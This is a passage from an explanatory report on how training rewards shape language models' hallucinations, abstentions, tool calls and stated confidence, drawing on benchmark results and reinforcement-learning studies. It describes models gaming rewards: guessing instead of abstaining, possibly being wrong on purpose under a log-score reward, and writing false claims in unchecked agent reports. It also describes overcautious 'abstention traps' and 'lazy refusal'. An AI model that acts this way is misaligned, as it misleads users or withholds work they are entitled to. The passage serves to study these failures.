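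Scores have risen a great deal since then. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new edition drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% right and, judging by its net score, about 22% wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered or partly answered. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank first if answers were graded only as right or wrong, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point.

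Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, and Carbon's is 11%. Fable 5.1's works out at about two-thirds, so when it doesn't get a question right, it has usually given a wrong answer instead of declining. A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier edition, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

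The benchmark counts towards a ranking that developers follow. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that, for version 4.0 of its main index, the company dropped three accuracy tests and added AA-Omniscience. None of this proves that the benchmark changed how developers train their models.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Training experiments give better evidence on cause and effect, because researchers can change the reward and hold the rest fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the averages over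 four question-answering benchmarks, with no documents to consult:

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

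The right-or-wrong reward made both models more accurate, but it also removed nearly all their abstentions and increased their wrong answers. With the three-way reward, Llama gave 5.7 percentage points fewer right answers than with the right-or-wrong reward, but 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. The three-way reward is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good.

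The rewards have this effect through the training method, GRPO, which samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from that question. Under the three-way reward, a group with $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers out of $G$ replies has an average of $(C-W)/G$. An abstention scores 0, so training applies the 50% threshold to each question by reinforcing abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discouraging it when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

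Changing the rewards changes the confidence threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) describes what amounts to training on an open rubric, in which the user states a risk level $t$ and abstaining earns $2t-1$. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when $p$ exceeds $t$.

### Training with a reward for honest confidence

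A model could instead always answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $r$ with each answer and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

$$R=y-(r-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest when $r=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its actual confidence.

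Some penalties for misjudged confidence don't work. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. It could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence, so training with this reward would teach it to be wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of source text, sometimes leaving out the relevant paragraphs. With ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. On six other benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

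After ordinary training, stated confidence was also useless for choosing what to check, because it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 50% of the time, no better than chance. With the Brier term, the figure was 69%, and 68% on the other benchmarks. An assistant that used this confidence to choose which five of forty claims to check would still miss many errors.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model's stated confidence also varies between answers with the same meaning. Instead of using stated confidence, it proposes rewarding agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence but asks the model to judge its reasoning as well as its answer.

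### Raters who can't see the errors

Developers also train assistants on human preferences. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that model scores highly. A rater who doesn't know the answer will often prefer a specific, confident reply to "I don't know", even if they strongly dislike errors.

Suppose a rater notices a share $d$ of false answers and gives those $-k$, gives 1 to anything that looks right and gives 0 to "I don't know". An answer then earns on average

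$$1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+k)$$

If $d$ is below $1/(1+k)$, this is positive for every $p$, so the rater always rewards guessing. With a penalty of 3, that happens when the rater catches fewer than a quarter of errors. The benefit of a check also shrinks to $(q-p)\,d\,(1+k)$. A rater who applies a penalty of 3 but notices only a fifth of errors rewards checking less than plain right-or-wrong grading does.

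The evidence for this effect is indirect. WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives some credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses language models as raters and instructs them to give 5 or 6 points out of 10 to fair replies that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect "I don't know" to score below a partly false answer. They also cite findings that model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits preference training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters can recognise those errors, which are much easier to catch than an invented birthday, so the improvement fits the formula.

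### Objections to penalising errors

Users may not want an assistant that abstains on more than half of their questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. About nine in ten of the guesses it withheld were wrong, so an answer would usually have given the user only a false belief. But someone trying to recall a film title may want even an unlikely guess, because they can recognise the right title when they see it. Open rubrics handle this difference well in a test, because each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge how much a wrong answer would matter to an ordinary user.

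A second objection is that developers don't train on leaderboards. OpenAI accepts in its post about the research, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their benchmark scores, which has a similar effect over time. In the TruthRL experiment, the right-or-wrong score was itself the training reward, which answers the objection more directly. Damani and colleagues note that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such a reward. Still, the pressure from leaderboards can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA.

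Excess caution is the risk with the most evidence. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used an earlier method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. Qwen's right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, so it had learned to withhold many answers it knew. Three-way rewards can also make a model too cautious. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. *KARL* (2026) calls the result an "abstention trap", in which accuracy stops improving or falls. If the model abstains in every sampled reply, all the rewards are equal and training no longer pushes it in any direction. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

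Smaller rewards for abstaining reduce the danger. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In Wei and colleagues' results, the drawback was greatest on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. Under the three-way reward, Qwen's wrong answers on MuSiQue fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. The model abstained on about nine questions in ten and, because it had no way to search, could do nothing more for the user.

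## What happens when tool use is trained on final answers alone?

If a developer gives a model a search engine and rewards it only for correct final answers, the model learns to search, because searching often leads to correct answers. But the reward doesn't depend on how many searches the model made or what it stated along the way. As a result, the same model can make unnecessary searches and still skip checks it needed.

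### How the training works

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how Search-R1, a 2025 method, trains models to search. The model reads a question, reasons in writing, then writes either a search query or an answer. After a query, a program adds the documents it finds to the context, and the model searches again or answers. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforces everything the model wrote in its better attempts at the question, including the queries. Models that run code can learn in the same way.

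Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and searches in four of them. Three of those four are right, compared with two of the four without a search. The average reward is 5/8, so each right attempt is 0.375 above average and each wrong one 0.625 below. The attempts with a search total +0.5 and the others −0.5, so training makes searching more likely.

A much smaller advantage would have the same effect in the long run. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition equivalent to the earlier rule that a check is worth making when $(q-p)L>c$. If training doesn't penalize tool calls, $c$ is zero, and the best policy is to call a tool whenever it raises the chance of a right answer, even by one in ten thousand.

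If all eight attempts at a question are right, every reward equals the average, and training on that question doesn't change the model. Questions the model can already answer therefore do little to discourage unnecessary tool calls, and a habit of calling tools learned on hard questions can carry over to easy ones.

Missed checks have a different cause. A coding agent trained only on whether its code passes the tests also writes a report, which doesn't affect the reward. If the report makes a false claim about what a program prints, the agent scores the same as if it had run the program first. In training, $L$ is zero for that claim, so even a check that takes no time or compute has no value. GRPO also makes careless steps in a successful attempt more likely, because it reinforces the whole attempt.

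*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives search agents some credit for abstaining, to discourage them from making up an answer when a search finds nothing. The amount depends on how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly. Too much credit would lead to what the paper calls "lazy refusal", in which the agent refuses instead of carrying out a search of several steps, because refusing is easier.

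### Over-search and under-search

*Search Wisely* measured both errors in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two search-trained models with 7 billion parameters, on questions that require several facts. The researchers split each attempt into steps. For each step with a search, they asked the model to answer its own query from memory and the text so far. R1-Searcher could do this for 20.2% of its search steps and Search-R1 for 27.7%. For each step without a search, they judged whether what the model wrote was correct. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%.

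Both measures are rough. A right answer from memory may be a lucky guess, and a wrong step may come from misreading documents the model already had, which another search wouldn't fix. But together they show that the models were somewhat selective about when to search. Search-R1 was right in 66% of the steps where it didn't search, and without searching would have been right in only 28% of the steps where it did. For R1-Searcher, the figures were 37% and 20%. On problems where R1-Searcher never searched, more than 72% of its steps were wrong. For that model, missed checks look like the bigger problem, even though this kind of reward doesn't penalize searching.

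The researchers' remedy rewards a right answer only if the model was confident in its search queries, giving every token in them a probability above 0.4. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the error rate in steps without a search from 42.0% to 34.7%, and the rate of unnecessary searches from 21.1% to 19.9%. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. The method worked only on a model that could already search. When the researchers used this reward from the start, the model never learned to search effectively.

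### Calls the model did not need

Zeng and colleagues measured what a model knows by having it answer each question 1,024 times without tools and taking the share of right answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They then gave the model an optional Python interpreter and asked each question eight more times.

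The models did not call tools less often as their tool-free accuracy rose, as they would have if they called tools only when needed. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question on questions it already got right more than 90% of the time without tools. On questions it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no calls, and so did Gemini 3. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on questions it got right 20% to 40% of the time without tools.

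The researchers call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion" and argue that models underestimate what they know. The number of calls can't show this, because a model that is 95% sure of its answer still has good reason to make a call when there is no penalty for it. The missing calls on hard questions are more worrying, although a short program may not help much with a competition problem. The number of calls also depends on the set-up. In another of the paper's tests, Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per easy GSM8K question.

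In that test, GPT-5.2 made 0.10 tool calls per easy question and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98. ReTool-32B, trained by reinforcement learning to use code, made 3.09. The four models with this kind of training averaged 65% more calls than ordinary open models, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence on cause. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, rewarding only the final answer, and tracked the number of calls during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

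Some of those extra calls were useful. Training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 40%. Still, all three models ended up making more calls than they needed, even by a generous estimate based on the most calls that earlier versions had used in successful attempts. But an outcome-only reward doesn't always increase calls on easy questions. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 1.0 calls per question to 0.5.

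### Do tools make easy questions harder?

Zeng and colleagues also report that tools lower accuracy on easy questions. They called a question easy for a model if it answered correctly in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and hard otherwise. They then used the same eight attempts as the baseline, which exaggerates the drop. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on every question and the tool makes no difference. The questions labeled easy, by luck, would average 61% without tools and the rest 31%, but both groups would average 50% with tools. The tool would appear to lower accuracy by 11 points on easy questions and raise it by 19 on hard ones.

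Combining the two groups removes this effect. The last column of the table does so, using the published group sizes.

| Model | Easy questions, without and with tools | Hard questions, without and with tools | All GSM8K questions, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 11.2%, 17.0% | 95.3%, 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0%, 86.5% | 11.9%, 62.9% | 85.2%, 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 9.0%, 20.1% | 96.3%, 91.8% |
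| ReTool-32B | 98.1%, 91.8% | 13.0%, 12.2% | 94.9%, 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2%, 97.6% | 8.1%, 10.3% | 96.1%, 94.6% |

Accuracy on the whole set fell for 13 of the 15 models with published group sizes, so selection can't fully explain the drop. In the test based on 1,024 attempts, luck hardly affects how the questions are sorted, and Qwen3-8B still did worse with tools on questions it got right more than about 80% of the time.

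Zeng and colleagues suggest that tool calls clutter the context and disrupt the model's reasoning. Faults in the test may also have contributed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the test's easy AIME problems fell from 99.75% to 52.25% when it had the option of using Python. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only about 36% of the school problems right without tools, which is implausibly low for that model and suggests that the test sometimes misread its answers.

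As the paper acknowledges, all of these tests involve mathematics and a code interpreter, so the results may not apply to web search. Repeated attempts are also a poor guide to facts that change, such as curl's options.

### Training on examples of when to call

One remedy is to train the model on examples of when to search and when to answer. Erbacher, Falissar and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigating Uncertainty* that Toolformer, an early tool-using model, searched the web for 99.3% of questions. They had a small model, T5-Large, answer a set of questions, replaced each wrong answer with a marker meaning "search", and trained the model on the result. On new questions, the trained model kept 78% of the original model's correct answers and replaced 77% of its wrong ones with a search request. It requested a search for 62% of questions overall. About 44% of the answers it still gave were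 wrong, because the original model had known so few.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained models on written reasons for using a tool or not at each step. They divided more than 3,000 questions into steps, and GPT-4o marked which steps needed a tool and explained why. For example, a model can recall which company Tim Cook is associated with but should look up the company's newest chip. After this training, five open models made 24% fewer tool calls on average and performed 37% better.

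The 37% is a relative improvement that combines very different tasks. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 53% to 54.75%, and Mistral Small's fell from 76% to 69.75%. Llama improved more on questions about recent facts, where its accuracy rose from 56% to 67% while its searches fell from about two per question to one.

The overuse rate is the share of all questions that a model can answer without tools but uses a tool for anyway. Training cut Llama's rate from 66% to 38% on GSM8K, but the rate stayed at about 35% on harder mathematics. The remaining overuse may be partly due to the labels. GPT-4o had labelled the steps once for all five models, so the labels couldn't reflect what each model could do without tools. Qian and colleagues also saw the opposite error in larger models such as GPT-4o, which sometimes failed to ask users for necessary details.

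Xu and colleagues built separate training labels for each model. They sampled the model's answers to each question many times, ranked the questions by how often it was right, and trained it to answer the top-ranked questions directly and call a tool for the rest. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B, left to decide for itself, searched on 78% of trivia questions and got 89.5% right. After training, it searched on 42% and got 91.1% right. The cutoff between the two groups matters because training on more examples with tool calls made the models less overconfident but more dependent on tools.

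Zeng and colleagues used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred solution in each pair it is shown. Both solutions in a pair were correct, but the preferred one had at most one tool call and the other had many. This training cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by 3 points. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7%, and its accuracy rose by 1 point. Its score fell from 43% to 33% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 27% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, but each contest has only 30 problems, so these changes may be due to chance.

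### Charging for calls

A developer can also penalize tool calls in the reward. Zeng and colleagues took models already trained on outcomes and continued training them with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one, minus 0.05 per call, though the right attempt with the fewest calls received the full point. This "balanced" reward cut calls by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.9 in the larger one.

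A penalty that low shouldn't discourage many useful calls. Ignoring the bonus for the fewest calls, a single call increases the expected reward when $1.95q>2p$, so it never has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. With the penalty Xu and colleagues set for a calculator, the gain would have to be 20 points.

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for a model that answers questions about images and can search with text or pictures. One reward scored only the outcome, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Another cut the reward for a right answer by 10% if the model had made any tool call. A third gave a bonus for searching on questions the model had failed in all eight attempts without tools, and for answering directly on the rest. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the share of questions with at least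 one tool call.

| Reward | SimpleVQA | InfoSeek | LiveVQA | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 58.5%, 99% | 52.1%, 100% | 32.3%, 100% | 58.5%, 100% |
| 10% off for any call | 54.7%, 63% | 49.7%, 83% | 29.1%, 88% | 48.2%, 91% |
| Bonus for the right decision | 58.6%, 75% | 55.3%, 90% | 32.5%, 94% | 55.2%, 97% |
| Larger bonus | 55.1%, 71% | 51.3%, 95% | 30.3%, 95% | 53.0%, 96% |

With the outcome-only reward, the model searched almost every time. With the 10% penalty, it became what Yan and colleagues call "tool-shy" and got fewer answers right. Skipped searches may not fully explain the drop, since on MMSearch the model with the penalty searched on only 5.5% fewer of the questions than the model with the bonus, but its accuracy was 7 points lower. The last row also weakens the case against penalties, because increasing the bonus from 20% to 30% of the reward lowered accuracy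 by 2 to 4 points, almost as much as the penalty did on three of the four sets. Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as stable under such changes.

### MASH

Penalizing searches can also teach a model to abstain. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained small Qwen models with a reward that shrinks as the model searches more, so that it should search only if it can't reliably answer from memory. They then removed the search engine and treated any attempt to search as "I don't know".

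The researchers tested three penalties for searching on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. With the mildest, the model searched once for nearly every question and got 59.8% right. The strictest gave no reward to an attempt that used search if any other attempt at the same question had succeeded without it. The model trained this way searched for 64% of questions and got 56.4% right. When the search engine was removed, this model abstained on 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. This nearly matched a method that first tests what the model knows and then trains it specifically to abstain. The three-way reward from the previous section made the model abstain on everything within 25 training steps, probably because the grader accepted only exact matches and so marked some right answers wrong.

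Gul and colleagues then replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the correct answer. The model should still have answered from memory when it could, to avoid the penalty for asking. But within 50 training steps it was asking for help on every question, even under the strictest penalty. Asking for help earned rewards so easily that the model never learned to answer without it.

### When a charge suppresses needed checks

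A penalty on searching suppresses needed checks if it is too high for the harm that errors do. In *MASH*, moving from the mildest penalty to the strictest saved about 36 searches per 100 questions but lost 3.4 right answers. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a search is worth more than about a tenth as much as avoiding a wrong answer. Compared with always searching, the Llama model trained by Xu and colleagues saved 58 searches per 100 trivia questions but lost 4.7 right answers, which puts its break-even ratio at about 8%. The earlier estimate of this ratio for coding agents was about 5%, and at that level both models would do better to search every time.

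Under some rewards, a lucky guess also counts as knowledge. Suppose a model answering from memory is right 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%. Yan and colleagues' bonus would then usually reward the model for answering directly, although four in five of its answers would be wrong. The strictest penalty in *MASH* has the same flaw, and 43% of the answers that the model trained with it gave from memory on Natural Questions were wrong. A reward based on the share of successful attempts would avoid this problem.

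Even a reasonable penalty for searching can make a model stop searching before it learns how. Its early searches seldom find the answer, so answering from memory earns more reward. When Gul and colleagues applied the strictest penalty from the start on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, the model stopped searching entirely and got 27% right. They avoided this by first training the model on 1,000 questions with a random number of searches in each solution, which taught it how to search but not when. With the same penalty, it then averaged 1.1 searches per question and got 53% right.

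Models miss some checks because the reward ignores what they say along the way. A penalty for each tool call can't correct this and may well make it worse. Suppose a coding agent has finished its work and could open the pull request to confirm that it contains the fix. With an outcome-only reward, that check doesn't affect the agent's score. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the check lowers the score, so training would discourage it. None of these experiments tested this, because they graded final answers and not reports. To make such a check worthwhile in training, a developer would have to grade the claims in the agent's report as well.

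## When does checking leave an answer no better, or worse?

Even if training rewarded every worthwhile check, some checks would leave a wrong answer in place and others would replace a right one. Let $a$ be the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. An assistant that is right from memory with probability $p$ is then right after checking with probability

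$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a$$

The check lowers accuracy when $p$ is above $a/(a+b)$. Suppose a search corrects 60% of wrong answers ($a = 0.6$) and spoils 5% of right ones ($b = 0.05$). If an assistant has a 50% chance of being right without searching, the search raises that to 77.5%. If it has a 95% chance, the search lowers that to about 93%, so the assistant should skip it even if it takes no time or money. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, search lowered the scores of about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's good paragraphs, although noise in the scoring exaggerates that figure.

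Checks fail in several ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong, out of date or incomplete | Curl's manual described a Kerberos login that no longer worked | Trying to log in |
| The query fits only one reading of the question | A search for UK voter ID rules finds the rule for England | Naming the country and the election |
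| The model misreads a sound result | It reports an old price as the current one | Finding the exact words that support the answer |
| The check tests something other than the claim | `curl --help` omits `--follow` whether or not curl has it | Running `curl -h all` |
| The result raises confidence more than it should | A search finds pages on the subject that lack the answer | Treating the claim as still unchecked |

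### Sources and queries

Changing the source can matter more than changing the model. Xuan and colleagues tested a search agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, on the same 1,000 short factual questions with two sources. It got 34.8% right with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% right with live web search. Its calibration error also fell from 0.610 to 0.213 with web search, without retraining. Two other models gained about 30 and 43 percentage points. The Wikipedia copy was both older and narrower than the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from age.

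An accurate source won't help if the search is based on a misreading of the question. If a user with curl 8.5.0 asks whether they can use the `--follow` option, a search leads to the current manual, which correctly describes it. Answering "yes" from that page will still mislead the user, because their version lacks the option. Searching again with the same words will probably turn up the same page and make the mistake look better supported.

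The assistant can often avoid this by including the missing condition in its answer. "Version 8.16.0 and later have it" is true whichever copy of curl the user means, though the user may still have to look up their version. When no single answer covers both readings, as when "Sky Blue" could mean a colour or a football club, the assistant has to choose one, describe both or ask which the user means.

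### Misread pages

A model can also open the right page and report something that isn't there. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a small experiment from September 2026. The company, which runs a marketplace where AI agents sell services to each other, asked models to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages. Each of the 42 tests used two pages that differed by one row, and only one page gave the answer. Both contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" when the question was about the current price.

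On the pages without the answer, 16 models made one up 70.7% of the time. When told to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, they still made one up 20.2% of the time. With that instruction, the rate ranged from one page in 36 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 19 in 36 for Solar Pro 4. The company ran each model only once, and a form with a space for the price may encourage a model to fill it in, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary questions. But the test isolates misreading, because each model was given the full text of an accurate page.

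### HalluHard

Errors of this kind are harder to notice when the source is a long document that the user is unlikely to open. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests for them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. After the tested model replies, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

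For the three subjects other than coding, the judging program extracts claims with their citations and searches for the sources. It can search up to five times per claim, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF each time. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if it installs or imports something that does not exist, or uses a nonexistent function or argument.

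In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a model recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and says that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cites a real paper correctly, but that paper says that the reference answers should not change over time. A user who checked only that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

These are the hallucination rates for two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search:

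| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without search | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The 60% for Opus 4.5 can include true claims, so it doesn't measure how much of what the model wrote was false. Outside coding, a true claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source does not support it, and a model without search has to cite sources from memory. Some of the improvement from search therefore comes from better citation, not better knowledge. For coding, the figure is the share of replies that contain something invented.

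Opus 4.5 did worse on coding with search than without it, and GPT-5.2 did worse on law, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The gap on coding was 3.3 percentage points across 600 replies, about 1.3 times its standard error. The gap on law was 2.1 points, about 1.2 times its standard error, based on at most 1,500 claims. Some of those claims come from the same conversation, which makes the gap even less certain. GPT-5.2's legal score also varied more with its reasoning setting than with search. Without search, it hallucinated in 28.8% of claims at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. So the results suggest that search had little benefit in these two cases, but they don't show that it did harm.

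The research questions show what search fixed and what it didn't:

| Model | Citation wrong, without and with search | Content unsupported, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6%, 7.0% | 83.9%, 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1%, 6.4% | 73.8%, 51.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source correctly, but the sources did not support about half of its claims. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may come partly from choosing sources it could read. Choosing an encyclopedia is sensible if it covers the claim, but a detail that appears only in a paper has to be checked in that paper.

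The judge is good but not accurate enough to settle small differences. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies and agreed on 92.5% of the content decisions. The judge matched their agreed labels on 87.9%, while an older method that reads only the short excerpts on a search results page matched them on 81.8%. This gap is about seven claims, which is weak evidence that opening the source helps, though the result is what one would expect.

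Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. An assistant's own earlier reply is therefore not evidence for a claim, and if the claim matters, the assistant has to return to the source.

### Confidence after a tool call

A failed check does more harm if it makes the assistant more confident in its answer, because the assistant and the user then have little reason to check again. Xuan and colleagues tested whether tools have this effect on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions from memory, then with a prompt that let it use a tool, and then after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

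The researchers compared its confidence only on questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups. If $D$ is that set of questions and $r_i$ is the confidence stated on question $i$, the mean confidence on incorrect predictions is

$$\mathrm{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} r_i$$

Each cell below gives the figures for memory, prompted tool use and trained tool use, in that order. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

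| Questions | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 |

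Search made the model more confident in its errors, and Python made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between answering from memory and trained tool use are statistically significant.

The increase in confidence on Natural Questions, from 0.879 to 0.948, is large enough to change whether an assistant that trusts its own confidence should check again. In the earlier coding example, a perfect one-call check was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 5.3%. By that threshold, the assistant would check again at 0.879, which implies a 12.1% chance of error, but not at 0.948, which implies 5.2%.

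However, these figures don't show that search made the model's confidence less accurate overall. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by nearly 28 percentage points, while confidence on errors rose by 7. If the model's overall confidence from memory was close to its confidence on errors, it was overconfident by about 0.72 before it had search, compared with a calibration error of 0.528 for the trained agent. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives 0.67 before and 0.699 after, so little changed. With search, the model gave fewer wrong answers but was more confident in them.

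The Python results are also less reassuring than the falling confidence suggests. Merely prompting the model to use Python lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%. Accuracy improved only after training, and even then the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on AIME 2024 was 86.8%.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the two tools fail differently. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something. The pages it returns usually share words with the query, and the model may mistake this for support. It may also treat searching as due diligence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the model used search only on factual questions and Python only on mathematics. The subject could therefore explain part of the difference. Each year's AIME set also has only 30 problems, and results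 from a single model with 3 billion parameters are a poor guide to how strongly current assistants show the effect.

### Rewards for honest confidence after a search

To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to state a confidence $r$ with each answer and tried two rewards. The first is a weighted version of the one Damani and colleagues used for models without tools:

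$$R=y-\lambda(r-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the confidence matters. When $\lambda$ is 1, as in the original, an answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. An agent with a 20% chance of getting a hard question right can expect only 0.04 for trying and reporting its confidence honestly, so it loses almost nothing by giving any answer and stating 0%.

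The second reward, called the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward or MSCR, treats right and wrong answers separately:

$$R=y\left[1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-r)^2\bigr)\right]-(1-y)\,\beta_2 r^2$$

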